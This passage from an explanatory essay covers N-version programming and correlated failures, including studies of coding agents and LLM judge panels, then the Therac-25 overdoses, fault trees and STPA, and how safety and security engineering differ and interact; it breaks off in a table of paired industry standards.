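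Bishop recommends good quality control whether or not a system uses voting between several versions of a program, and would sometimes get diversity from a second protective system that works differently instead. Reliable software can still be unsafe, and three perfect versions of the chemical reactor's program would all have kept the valves still.

### Failures too rare to test for

Testers can measure common failures in programs that fail fairly often, but critical systems in commercial aviation should fail no more than about once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still need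 114 years.

Independence seems to offer a way round this. Three versions that each fail once in a million runs would defeat a vote only about 3 times in a trillion, and testers can measure a failure rate of one in a million. But this only moves the difficulty to the assumption, as another of Butler and Finelli's examples shows:

1. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours, which testers can measure.
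2. If the failures are independent, any two versions will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Three versions form three pairs, so the vote fails about 3 times in 10 billion hours.
3. In reality, a shared fault makes versions fail together once in 10 million hours.
4. The testers run the system for 100 years, or 876,000 hours. They have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no common failure at all.

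After a century of clean results, the testers might reasonably conclude that the versions were independent, but the system would fail more than 300 times as often as they calculated.

Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore disprove independence, but they can't confirm it for programs that hardly ever fail. Hardware engineers can't prove independence by testing either. They can separate the copies physically, but that doesn't protect against a flaw in the shared design. Butler and Finelli concluded that for systems that hardly ever fail, experiments could not settle whether voting or formal verification was better, so engineers would have to choose by extrapolation or some other kind of reasoning.

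### Language models as programmers

Developers mostly reserved N-version programming for safety-critical systems because several versions cost several times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. The models came from several companies and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

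| | Students, 1984 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 of 69 |
| Programs that never failed in a million runs | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' failures look less closely related than the students', but one very poor program accounts for most of the 115 coincidences expected if failures were independent. Among the programs written in Rust, about 5 were expected, and the researchers counted 419.

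Most of the common failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program needs the smallest circle containing them. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems.

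Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures in a million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. Voting got rid of the worst program, which alone had 10,469 failures, and raised the share of systems with no failures from 56 to 68 per cent. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, compared with about 406 for the faulty single programs other than the worst. Voting made a system less likely to contain the circle mistake, but didn't help once two of the three programs had it.

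Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a wider range of problems with smaller or older models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and the researchers discarded any program that failed three basic tests. On an average problem, 66 per cent of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, that share was 24 per cent.

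Using different models therefore helped, changing the programming language helped less, and rewording the instructions hardly helped at all. But no pair of models beat the best single model. Programs could also look more diverse than they were. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use panels of language models to grade other models' answers, and sometimes train models on the grades. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

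The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

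A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the loss. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many judges with this correlation join the panel, the result stays below 1/r, or about 2.6.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 on such tasks. That comparison is less secure, because it treats the people as interchangeable and draws their answers from the same pool that defined the correct answers.

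Models tend to make the same errors on more than one kind of question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A panel of models can still be sensible for someone who doesn't know which model is best, since finding out requires questions with known answers.

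Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The tasks and measures differ too much to say which pattern is more general.

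Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well newer models judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how hard weaker models found the questions barely changed the correlation among the leading models, and the study doesn't identify the cause.

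Mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independent information. Six leading models and five smaller open ones were together worth 3.8 independent judges, twice as many as the six leading models alone. The mixed panel was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok on the benchmark where the leading models did well (91.5 per cent against 93.3), but more accurate on a harder benchmark about safety (71.3 per cent against 68.0). Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before choosing how to combine their votes.

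## The Therac-25 and the split between system safety and software engineering

Making a program more reliable, by voting or other means, doesn't necessarily make the machine it controls safer. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-version experiment with John Knight, has argued this since the 1980s. The best-known evidence comes from the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Nobody held an official investigation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

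### How the machine worked

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), whose main business was nuclear reactors, began selling the Therac-25 in late 1982, and eleven went into service. The machine's electron beam could treat shallow tumours directly. For deeper tumours, the electrons hit a target to produce X-rays. This required a beam about 100 times stronger, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed most of them.

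A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. In the electron position, it places magnets there to spread the beam, and in the X-ray position, it places the target and the filter there. In a third position, a mirror and a light show the operator where the beam will fall, and the beam should be off. The main danger is that the beam fires at X-ray strength when the turntable is not in the X-ray position.

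AECL and a French company, CGR, had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding computers to machines that could run without them. The Therac-20 kept its interlocks, devices that stop the beam from coming on if the machine is set up wrongly, and had separate circuits to monitor the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and left out many of these devices, since software could make the same checks.

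One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from code for the Therac-6 and borrowing some routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient | AECL's response |
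|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital that the error it suspected was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer, but would have needed a new hip because of the overdose | Blamed a switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably lower | Needed skin grafts | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
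| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died five months later | Suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's later test | Died three weeks later | Reproduced the error after the hospital explained how |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April | Found another software fault |

In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription was for electrons, and quickly changed the entry to "e". The screen showed "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documents explained only as a "dose input 2" error. The screen showed a dose of 6 units out of 202, because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause. The patient was getting up to look for help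 when the beam came on again. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.

Three weeks later the same operator saw the same message, and another patient was burned. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to reproduce the fault. This took practice because the error occurred only if they edited the prescription fast enough.

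### The faults in the program

Leveson and Turner reconstruct the Tyler fault from AECL's own description:

1. The operator enters "x" and moves to the bottom of the screen. The program treats the prescription as complete and starts setting several magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
2. The operator goes back, changes "x" to "e", and returns to the bottom before the eight seconds are up.
3. The part of the program that sets the beam looks for changes only during the first of several short delays. It misses the correction and leaves the beam at X-ray strength.
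4. Another part of the program picks up the correction and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. No part of the program checks that the beam and the turntable match.

The fault therefore became more likely as operators gained experience and typed faster.

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain number wasn't zero. To keep the number above zero, the program added 1 on every pass through a setup routine, which ran several hundred times before a treatment. But the number was stored in a single byte, which can't hold more than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes, while the mirror was still in the beam's path. AECL fixed this by giving the number a constant value.

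### Why AECL did not believe the hospitals

After the first accident, the physicist at Marietta phoned AECL to ask whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. The company's engineers took three days to reply that it couldn't. The patient sued in November 1985, yet AECL staff who visited Tyler the following March reportedly told Hager that they knew of no overdoses. Leveson and Turner think the company had no procedure for following up accident reports.

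A safety calculation made things worse. AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton accident, but it suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It changed the design and told hospitals that this had reduced the hazard "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. The physicist at Yakima later gave that figure as a reason for not suspecting the machine when a patient there developed striped burns. The staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, and found that they didn't.

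Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, guesses that AECL multiplied the switch's probability of failure, typically 1 in 100,000, by the failure probabilities of the other safeguards. This would be reasonable arithmetic for an AND gate in a fault tree, but it doesn't measure the risk of an accident that the switch didn't cause.

Operators also had little reason to take error messages seriously. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In November 1985 Canadian regulators asked AECL to make the machine shut down completely after such a malfunction. AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable, which AECL did not install at the time. A Vancouver clinic added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

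After the second Tyler accident, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. In February 1987, after the last accident, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment on the machine. AECL's final plan, that July, included a turntable sensor and a circuit that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

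### Safety and reliability

Leveson's survey *Software Safety: Why, What, and How* appeared in June 1986, two months after the second Tyler accident. It argued that safety was a different problem from reliability and needed its own research. Some of the best ways to prevent accidents don't make failures less frequent.

The Therac-25's software was reliable but unsafe. According to *Medical Devices*, it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault, which made it unreliable, but it was safe because its protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. The University of Chicago used one to train students, and whenever a new class arrived, the machine blew fuses or tripped breakers as often as three times a week. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, the physicist there, found that the students' unusual ways of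 editing prescriptions were triggering the same bug.

This comparison is strong evidence that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer who read only the faulty code could not have told whether it would kill a patient or blow a fuse. But the Therac-25 is a less clear example of reliability than it seems. Its software rarely caused an overdose, but the machine as a whole stopped so often that operators learned to ignore its warnings. In that respect, a more reliable machine would also have been safer.

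### How the software fell between two fields

AECL carried out a safety analysis, a fault tree dated March 1983. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the tree. They noted that programs don't wear out, and attributed computer errors to faulty components and random electrical disturbances. The tree included a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy" and assigned it a probability of 1 in 100 billion, with no justification in the report.

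Neither the analysts nor AECL's testers had the job of asking how the program could harm a patient. The analysts had treated the computer as a part that works until it breaks, and had left programming errors to the testers. But the testers did only a "small amount" of work on the software by itself and mostly tested the complete machine. In any case, a software tester would have compared the program with its specification, and AECL seems to have had very little documentation of what the program should do.

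AECL doesn't seem to have practised either system safety or software engineering well, so it would be too simple to blame a failure of communication between two groups of experts there. Frank Houston of the FDA wrote that many small medical device firms were "resistant to or uninformed of" both disciplines, though AECL was not a small firm. The separation between the disciplines still mattered. The Pentagon required its contractors to record each hazard and track it until someone dealt with it. Manufacturers outside the military did this less often, and no hospital had the Pentagon's power to require it.

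Reusing code from the older machines may have added to AECL's confidence. The quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. Those routines had worked for years in a machine with interlocks, but that was poor evidence that they would work safely in a machine without them.

### A fault tree for the overdose

A fault tree that included the software would have had a concentrated beam reaching the patient at the top. Below that, an AND gate would join two conditions: the beam doesn't match the turntable's position, and nothing stops the beam in time. Under the mismatch, an OR gate would join a stuck turntable, a false signal from a switch and a wrong command from the program. An analyst could then look for any single event that could cause the accident alone.

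If a mismatch occurs once in 1,000 treatments, and the safeguards fail to stop the beam once in 1,000 mismatches, the accident should occur once in a million treatments. This calculation is fair for the Therac-20, where separate circuits stopped the beam. In the Therac-25, the same program set the beam, moved the turntable and made many of the checks. A single mistake in that program could both cause the mismatch and keep the safeguards from stopping the beam, in which case the accident might occur as often as once in 1,000 treatments. N-version programming had the same problem because it relied on the assumption that failures were independent.

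AECL's second safety analysis, done after the accidents, did include software. It treated any combination of software faults as a single event, and if software caused the initial fault, it assumed that no other software would limit the damage. The analysts used one failure rate for every kind of software event, which Leveson and Turner compare to using one rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. But the analysis, which also involved an outside consultant's inspection of the code, led to ten hardware changes. The most important were interlocks to back up the software's control of the beam's energy and spread. Fault tree analysis could therefore help once it included software, even though the failure rates meant little.

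### STPA and accidents as failures of control

Leveson later developed a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), because a search for broken parts can miss accidents like the chemical reactor's, where nothing broke. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organization, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its commands using a "process model", its picture of the state of the process. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) explains that accidents often happen when this picture is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose software worked as designed but disabled a thruster in flight because its process model was wrong.

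The method has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out. For the Therac-25 they might go as follows:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injured patient, and the hazard is a beam too strong for the tissue it hits.
2. Draw the control structure. The operator gives commands to the computer, which controls the turntable, the magnets and the beam. Switches and radiation detectors send information back to the computer, and the screen shows some of it to the operator. The hospital, AECL and the regulators belong in the drawing too, since they give instructions and receive reports.
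3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone or something might give the unsafe command.

In the third step, analysts consider four possibilities for every command. For "beam on", they could write:

| How the command could be unsafe | In the Therac-25 |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The patient goes untreated, which is a different hazard |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The beam comes on at X-ray strength while the turntable is in the electron or mirror position |
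| It comes too early or too late | The beam comes on before the program has acted on the operator's correction |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The beam stays on for 0.3 seconds while the program waits for three high readings in a row |

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for explanations. The program might give the dangerous command because it still has the old prescription, or because it has skipped the turntable check. The analyst would then examine the operator's "proceed" command in the same way. The operator pressed "P" because the screen reported a low dose, and because she had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible. At the next level up, AECL kept the machines in use because it did not connect the reports of injuries with the Therac-25. The operator and the company both acted on mistaken beliefs, so the analyst can treat them in the same way as the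 program.

A fault tree shows more clearly than STPA that the two branches depend on one computer. STPA makes it harder to leave out the operator's screen and AECL's handling of complaints, which a fault tree includes only if someone thinks of them as causes. Neither method is likely to find the byte that returned to zero, though either could show that the machine needed a check outside the software. Both analyses are much easier for someone who already knows how the patients died.

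### How STPA compares with older methods

Some experimental evidence favours STPA. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart looked for software safety requirements using fault trees, STPA or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst considers what would happen if each component failed. STPA was the most effective and fault trees the least. STPA also took longer than the other two, which took about the same time. The students found all three equally easy to understand and use.

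This is only a modest result because the study used so few students, who had learned the methods in tutorials. The researchers planned to repeat the work with professionals. Leveson (2003) also found an STPA analysis more complete than a fault tree, but she invented STPA, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

Users have had particular trouble with the fourth step of STPA. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) was written for people using the method on real projects, but in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) was still proposing a more formal way to write the explanations, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. This suggests that reviewers had found it hard to tell whether an analysis was complete.

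STPA also doesn't produce a probability. Leveson omitted it deliberately because she considers such numbers misleading for software. But engineers still have to get a number from another source if their customer wants a failure rate or if they have to grade hazards by likelihood under MIL-STD-882.

### What changed and what did not

AECL could sell the Therac-25 in the United States without full FDA approval if it notified the agency beforehand and showed that the machine was as safe and effective as one already on the market. Hospitals did not have to report accidents, and a government study found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report such incidents to the manufacturer and the FDA.

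The FDA also extended its procedures and guidelines to cover software. While AECL was repairing the Therac-25, the FDA repeatedly asked for a documented test plan and insisted on rigorous testing after every software change. The need for this was clear from one set of results AECL submitted, which appeared to show that its correction of the editing fault didn't work. The company explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

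In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that much had stayed the same after thirty years. Engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software and assuming that code that had worked in one system would be safe in another. The FDA had responded well to the accidents, but its later work was weak and put more effort into collecting reports than into preventing harm. Radiation overdoses still happened. Computers now kept detailed records, which the Therac-25 had lacked the memory to do, but there was often too much data for anyone to notice a problem in time.

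Leveson's main complaint was that nearly all standards concentrated on whether a program met its requirements, although almost all accidents involving software came from mistakes in the requirements. By this account, the Therac-25 is unusual because its coding errors played a direct part, and the chemical reactor is a more typical case.

Leveson also argued that engineers should stop relying on calculated probabilities. In every software-related accident Leveson had studied, someone had used such a calculation to argue that the accident could not happen. But accident reports are a biased sample, because a system whose calculation was right produces no accident to investigate. Leveson's other evidence is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and so excludes predicted probabilities. Before the Navy set up the programme in 1963, it lost a submarine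 about every three years. In the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. At the old rate, it would have lost about 18. The improvement is too large to be luck, but it doesn't show how much the ban on probabilities contributed.

### The case for ordinary software practice

Software engineers had good reasons for not adopting system safety's methods. Most programs do not control anything that can injure people. A hazard analysis of a payroll system would take time away from testing, which finds the faults that payroll systems have with little effort. Leveson accepts that some practices may be fine for websites and office software, but objects to using them where lives are at stake.

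Testing might also have helped more with the Therac-25 than critics of testing allow. *Medical Devices* argues that standard tests would probably have missed the known errors. But the students in Chicago kept triggering the editing fault by accident, which was in effect random testing. Running the setup routine 300 times with the turntable in the wrong position would probably have exposed the other fault. AECL did so little testing of the software alone that the accidents are weak evidence about what good testing could have achieved.

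The students' machine, however, blew a fuse whenever they triggered the bug. A tester at AECL who typed just as carelessly on a Therac-25 would have seen "Malfunction 54" and a low dose reading. To recognise this as an overdose, the tester would have had to know that a strong enough beam can overwhelm the detectors.

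## Safety engineering and security engineering

Safety engineers study accidents, so they can usually assume that nobody wants the system to cause harm. Nobody wanted the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to hurt patients, for example. Security engineers study people who cause harm on purpose and who try something else when a defence stops them. Both fields look for ways a system could cause a loss, but they have separate standards, assessors and teams.

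### Accidents and adversaries

Safety and security engineering differ in more than whether the harm is intended. In *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues point out that safety engineers do much of their work while designing a system, whereas security engineers have to keep defending it afterwards. Safety engineers can also learn from records of past failures, but records of past attacks are of little use for predicting the next one because attackers keep changing their targets and methods.

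For a long time, safety engineers commonly assumed that nobody could interfere with their systems, because the systems had no outside connections or ran unusual software (Menon and Vidalis, *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*). The safety standards reflect this assumption. After hackers took remote control of a Jeep's brakes and steering in 2015, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues examined several standards in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* and found that they covered failures and some foreseeable misuse, but hardly covered sabotage. ISO 26262, the car standard, did not mention security. IEC 61508, the general standard for control systems, recommended analysing foreseeable attacks but referred readers to a separate security standard for guidance. A company could therefore get a safety certificate for a product that a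 hacker could make dangerous.

Paul (2016), in *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*, notes that governments have often handed safety regulation to international bodies but regard security as a matter of national sovereignty. Paul also found that the two communities had separate conferences and journals, and that very few courses taught both subjects. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the discovery in 2010 of Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iranian uranium centrifuges, persuaded more people that the two communities could not keep ignoring each other.

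Most of the interest came from the safety side, which makes sense because a hacked brake can cause an accident, while a worn brake is rarely a security problem. Paul found that security specialists reused safety techniques mainly to keep systems running and data intact, and less to protect secrets.

### Methods that crossed

Safety and security engineering have still borrowed a good deal from each other. *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2013) draws on 201 references to survey the methods that engineers had moved between the two fields. Its examples cover system architecture, diagrams, risk analysis, and techniques for preventing or tolerating faults. Most of the methods below moved from safety to security.

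| Original method | Version in the other field | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Attack tree, with an attacker's goal at the top | Safety to security |
| Guide words, which prompt analysts to ask what happens if, say, a signal comes too late | A longer list of words for finding security threats | Safety to security |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | A version that also covers vulnerabilities | Safety to security |
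| Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes, a kind of fault tree in which one event can trigger another | The same diagrams, with attacks as events | Safety to security |
| Security kernel | Safety kernel, a small protected program that enforces safety rules | Security to safety |

Both fields also use defence in depth, meaning overlapping protections that keep a single failure or breach from defeating the whole system. It is harder to say which field used it first.

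### From fault tree to attack tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced many programmers to the method with a tree for opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. These are alternatives, so an OR gate joins them. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to both listen to the owner and get the owner to say it, so an AND gate joins those two steps.

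Schneier's attack tree looks very much like a fault tree, but his article does not mention fault trees. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) write that fault trees "certainly inspired" his way of calculating. McDermott (2000) instead describes the attack tree as a combination of a project manager's task breakdown and a diagram from logic. Stoelinga and colleagues trace the idea to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991, and the evidence they quote for a link with safety is again that the trees look alike. Security engineers probably borrowed the fault tree, but some may have arrived at the same diagram independently.

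An example from Stoelinga and colleagues uses the front door of a house. The fault tree is for an accident:

- Someone is locked in during a fire (AND)
  - A fire breaks out
  - The door is locked

The attack tree is for a burglary:

- A burglar gets in through the door (OR)
  - The burglar forces the door
  - The burglar walks through it (AND)
    - The burglar tries the door
    - The door is unlocked

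The OR gates in the two kinds of tree need different arithmetic. If a machine stops when either of two parts fails, and the parts fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it stops with probability

p₁ + p₂ − p₁ × p₂

because both parts are in use all the time. A burglar chooses one way in and will choose the better one, so the probability of a break-in is

max(p₁, p₂)

Suppose a burglar who tries the door finds it unlocked 10 per cent of the time, and one who tries to force it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The owner is considering either a lock that closes by itself, so that the door is never unlocked, or a stronger door that a burglar can force only 5 per cent of the time.

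| | Fault-tree formula | Attack-tree formula |
|---|---|---|
| Door as it is | 37 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Self-closing lock | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Stronger door | 14.5 per cent | 10 per cent |

The self-closing lock achieves nothing, because this burglar was always going to force the door, but it still lowers the risk calculated with the fault-tree formula. The stronger door helps only until walking in becomes easier than forcing it. The attack-tree formula assumes that the burglar knows the odds and gets one attempt. A burglar who can try the handle and then force the door succeeds 37 per cent of the time, if the two chances are independent.

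In Schneier's own example, an OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND gate adds the costs of its branches. The cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment was to bribe someone who knew the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats.

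An attacker can also defeat an AND gate. For accidental fires, an engineer can multiply the chance of a fire by the chance that the door is locked, but this calculation fails for arson because an arsonist can lock the door first. Backup systems rely on the same kind of multiplication, and Menon and Vidalis warn that a deliberate attack can undermine them because it is not random.

The probability of an attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Engineers often calculate risk as likelihood times consequence. Menon and Vidalis say this assumes that the two are independent. A lock on a jeweller's shop wears out no faster than one on a garden shed, but burglars are much more likely to target the shop.

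Researchers who combined the two kinds of tree often overlooked these differences. Stoelinga and colleagues compared ten methods for analysing safety and security together. Six combined fault trees with attack trees, and the calculations for all six ignored the difference between the OR gates. Stoelinga and colleagues also found no large case studies of any of the ten. Researchers are still trying to connect the two fields. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents SAFT-GT, a set of tools for doing so.

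### Conflicting requirements

The front door also shows how the fields can conflict. A security engineer wants it locked against burglars, while a safety engineer wants people to be able to get out in a fire. Karanikas (2018) mentions a similar conflict over the locked cockpit doors of airliners, which keep out hijackers but can also keep out someone who needs to help the pilot.

Some designs reduce the conflict. A heavy fire door slows both flames and burglars. A lock that opens when the fire alarm sounds lets people out in a fire, but a burglar can open it by setting off the alarm. The security engineer therefore has to review every change the safety engineer makes, and vice versa.

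Conflicts of this kind are less visible in computers. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a program takes to encrypt data. Adding random delays hides the pattern, but a safety engineer needs to know the longest time a brake command could take. After a break-in, security staff may want to isolate a computer or shut it down for analysis, which could be dangerous if it controls something that cannot simply stop.

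Updates cause conflict throughout a product's life. Security engineers want to install corrections quickly, while safety engineers have to check the effect of every change and may need to have the system certified again. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, illustrates the delays with the Aurora test of 2007, in which researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-tonne generator in less than four minutes. They attacked it through the protective relays that should stop a generator from connecting to the power grid when the two are out of step, because the strain can wreck the generator.

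The laboratory had described this kind of weakness in 2004. By 2013 only two relay suppliers offered a device to prevent the attack, and engineers were still studying the problem in 2016. Recertification is one reason such corrections take years, but it can't explain all the delay. One of the test's directors said it had been hard to convince policy makers with no technical background.

Safety engineers encourage companies to publish reports of accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them, whereas security engineers are more careful about what they publish because describing a weakness can help the next attacker. In 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security mistakenly released the video of the Aurora test and 840 pages of documents to someone who had asked about a different Aurora. The documents could help attackers destroy generators as well as help operators protect them.

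### One process or two

Companies can deal with these conflicts by merging safety and security work into one process, or by keeping two processes and connecting them. Paul reports arguments for both. Merging lets companies consider safety and security together from the start, which is useful because attacks can cause accidents and the two teams' precautions can contradict each other. But the two kinds of work follow different timetables, the people who do them belong to different communities, and merging them takes time and money.

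STPA-Sec is one candidate for a shared method. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed it from STPA, Leveson's method for treating accidents as failures of control. In STPA-Sec, the analyst also considers an attacker who inserts false commands or falsifies feedback. In a machine like the Therac-25, a false signal about the turntable would be equally dangerous whether it came from a worn switch or an intruder. Because STPA-Sec doesn't calculate probabilities, it avoids the problem with OR gates but gives a company little help in deciding which attacks to prepare for first.

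Specialists disagree about how similar the fields are. The book *The Coupling of Safety and Security* includes both Leveson's chapter "Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin" and David Brooks and Michael Coole's "Divergence of Safety and Security".

Hänninen and colleagues see a practical obstacle to fully merging the safety and security processes. A merged process may not follow the steps that a safety standard requires, so companies can't use it until the standard changes, and new editions usually take about ten years. They suggest keeping the existing safety process but adding saboteurs and outside connections to its initial description of the system. They tried this on vehicles that carry material through an underground mine, including some that an operator can drive from the surface. They "quite easily" found hazards that the usual analysis would have missed because the causes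 were not failures. They tested their own method on only one system, but the result is plausible because the usual analysis had excluded attackers from the beginning.

Aviation tried something closer to a merger and then moved away from it. The 2010 edition of its security standard, DO-326, put security work inside the safety process. Drafts from 2013 placed the two side by side, and the 2014 edition, DO-326A, put ordinary system engineering between them. Security staff could still pass information directly to safety staff, but the standard did not require it. Paul says the committee argued a lot about this, and that some regulators had preferred the side-by-side arrangement. The change is good evidence of what the industry could agree on, but not of which arrangement makes aircraft safer.

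Johnson proposes a compromise called independent co-assurance. Each team keeps its own methods, but the teams agree in advance on shared terms and on what information they will exchange and when. They then link their documents so that when one changes, they can see which parts of the other to review. In the front door example, the safety team would have to report the automatic release at the next exchange, and the security team would add "set off the fire alarm" to its attack tree.

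Johnson tested parts of the framework in case studies, including one on an insulin pump. The studies suggest that it helps people find connections between the two kinds of risk, as well as gaps in how an organization handles them. Johnson wanted a sounder argument that a system is safe and secure, so the studies don't show whether the framework reduces risk. But it suits the differences between the fields better than a full merger would, because each team can calculate risk in the way that fits its problem, and security staff can respond to new attacks without repeating the whole safety analysis.

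### Paired standards in practice

Three industries now have separate standards for safety and security, along with some guidance on connecting them.

| Industry | Safety | Security | Guidance on connecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 | ISO/SAE 21434 | SAE J3061 |
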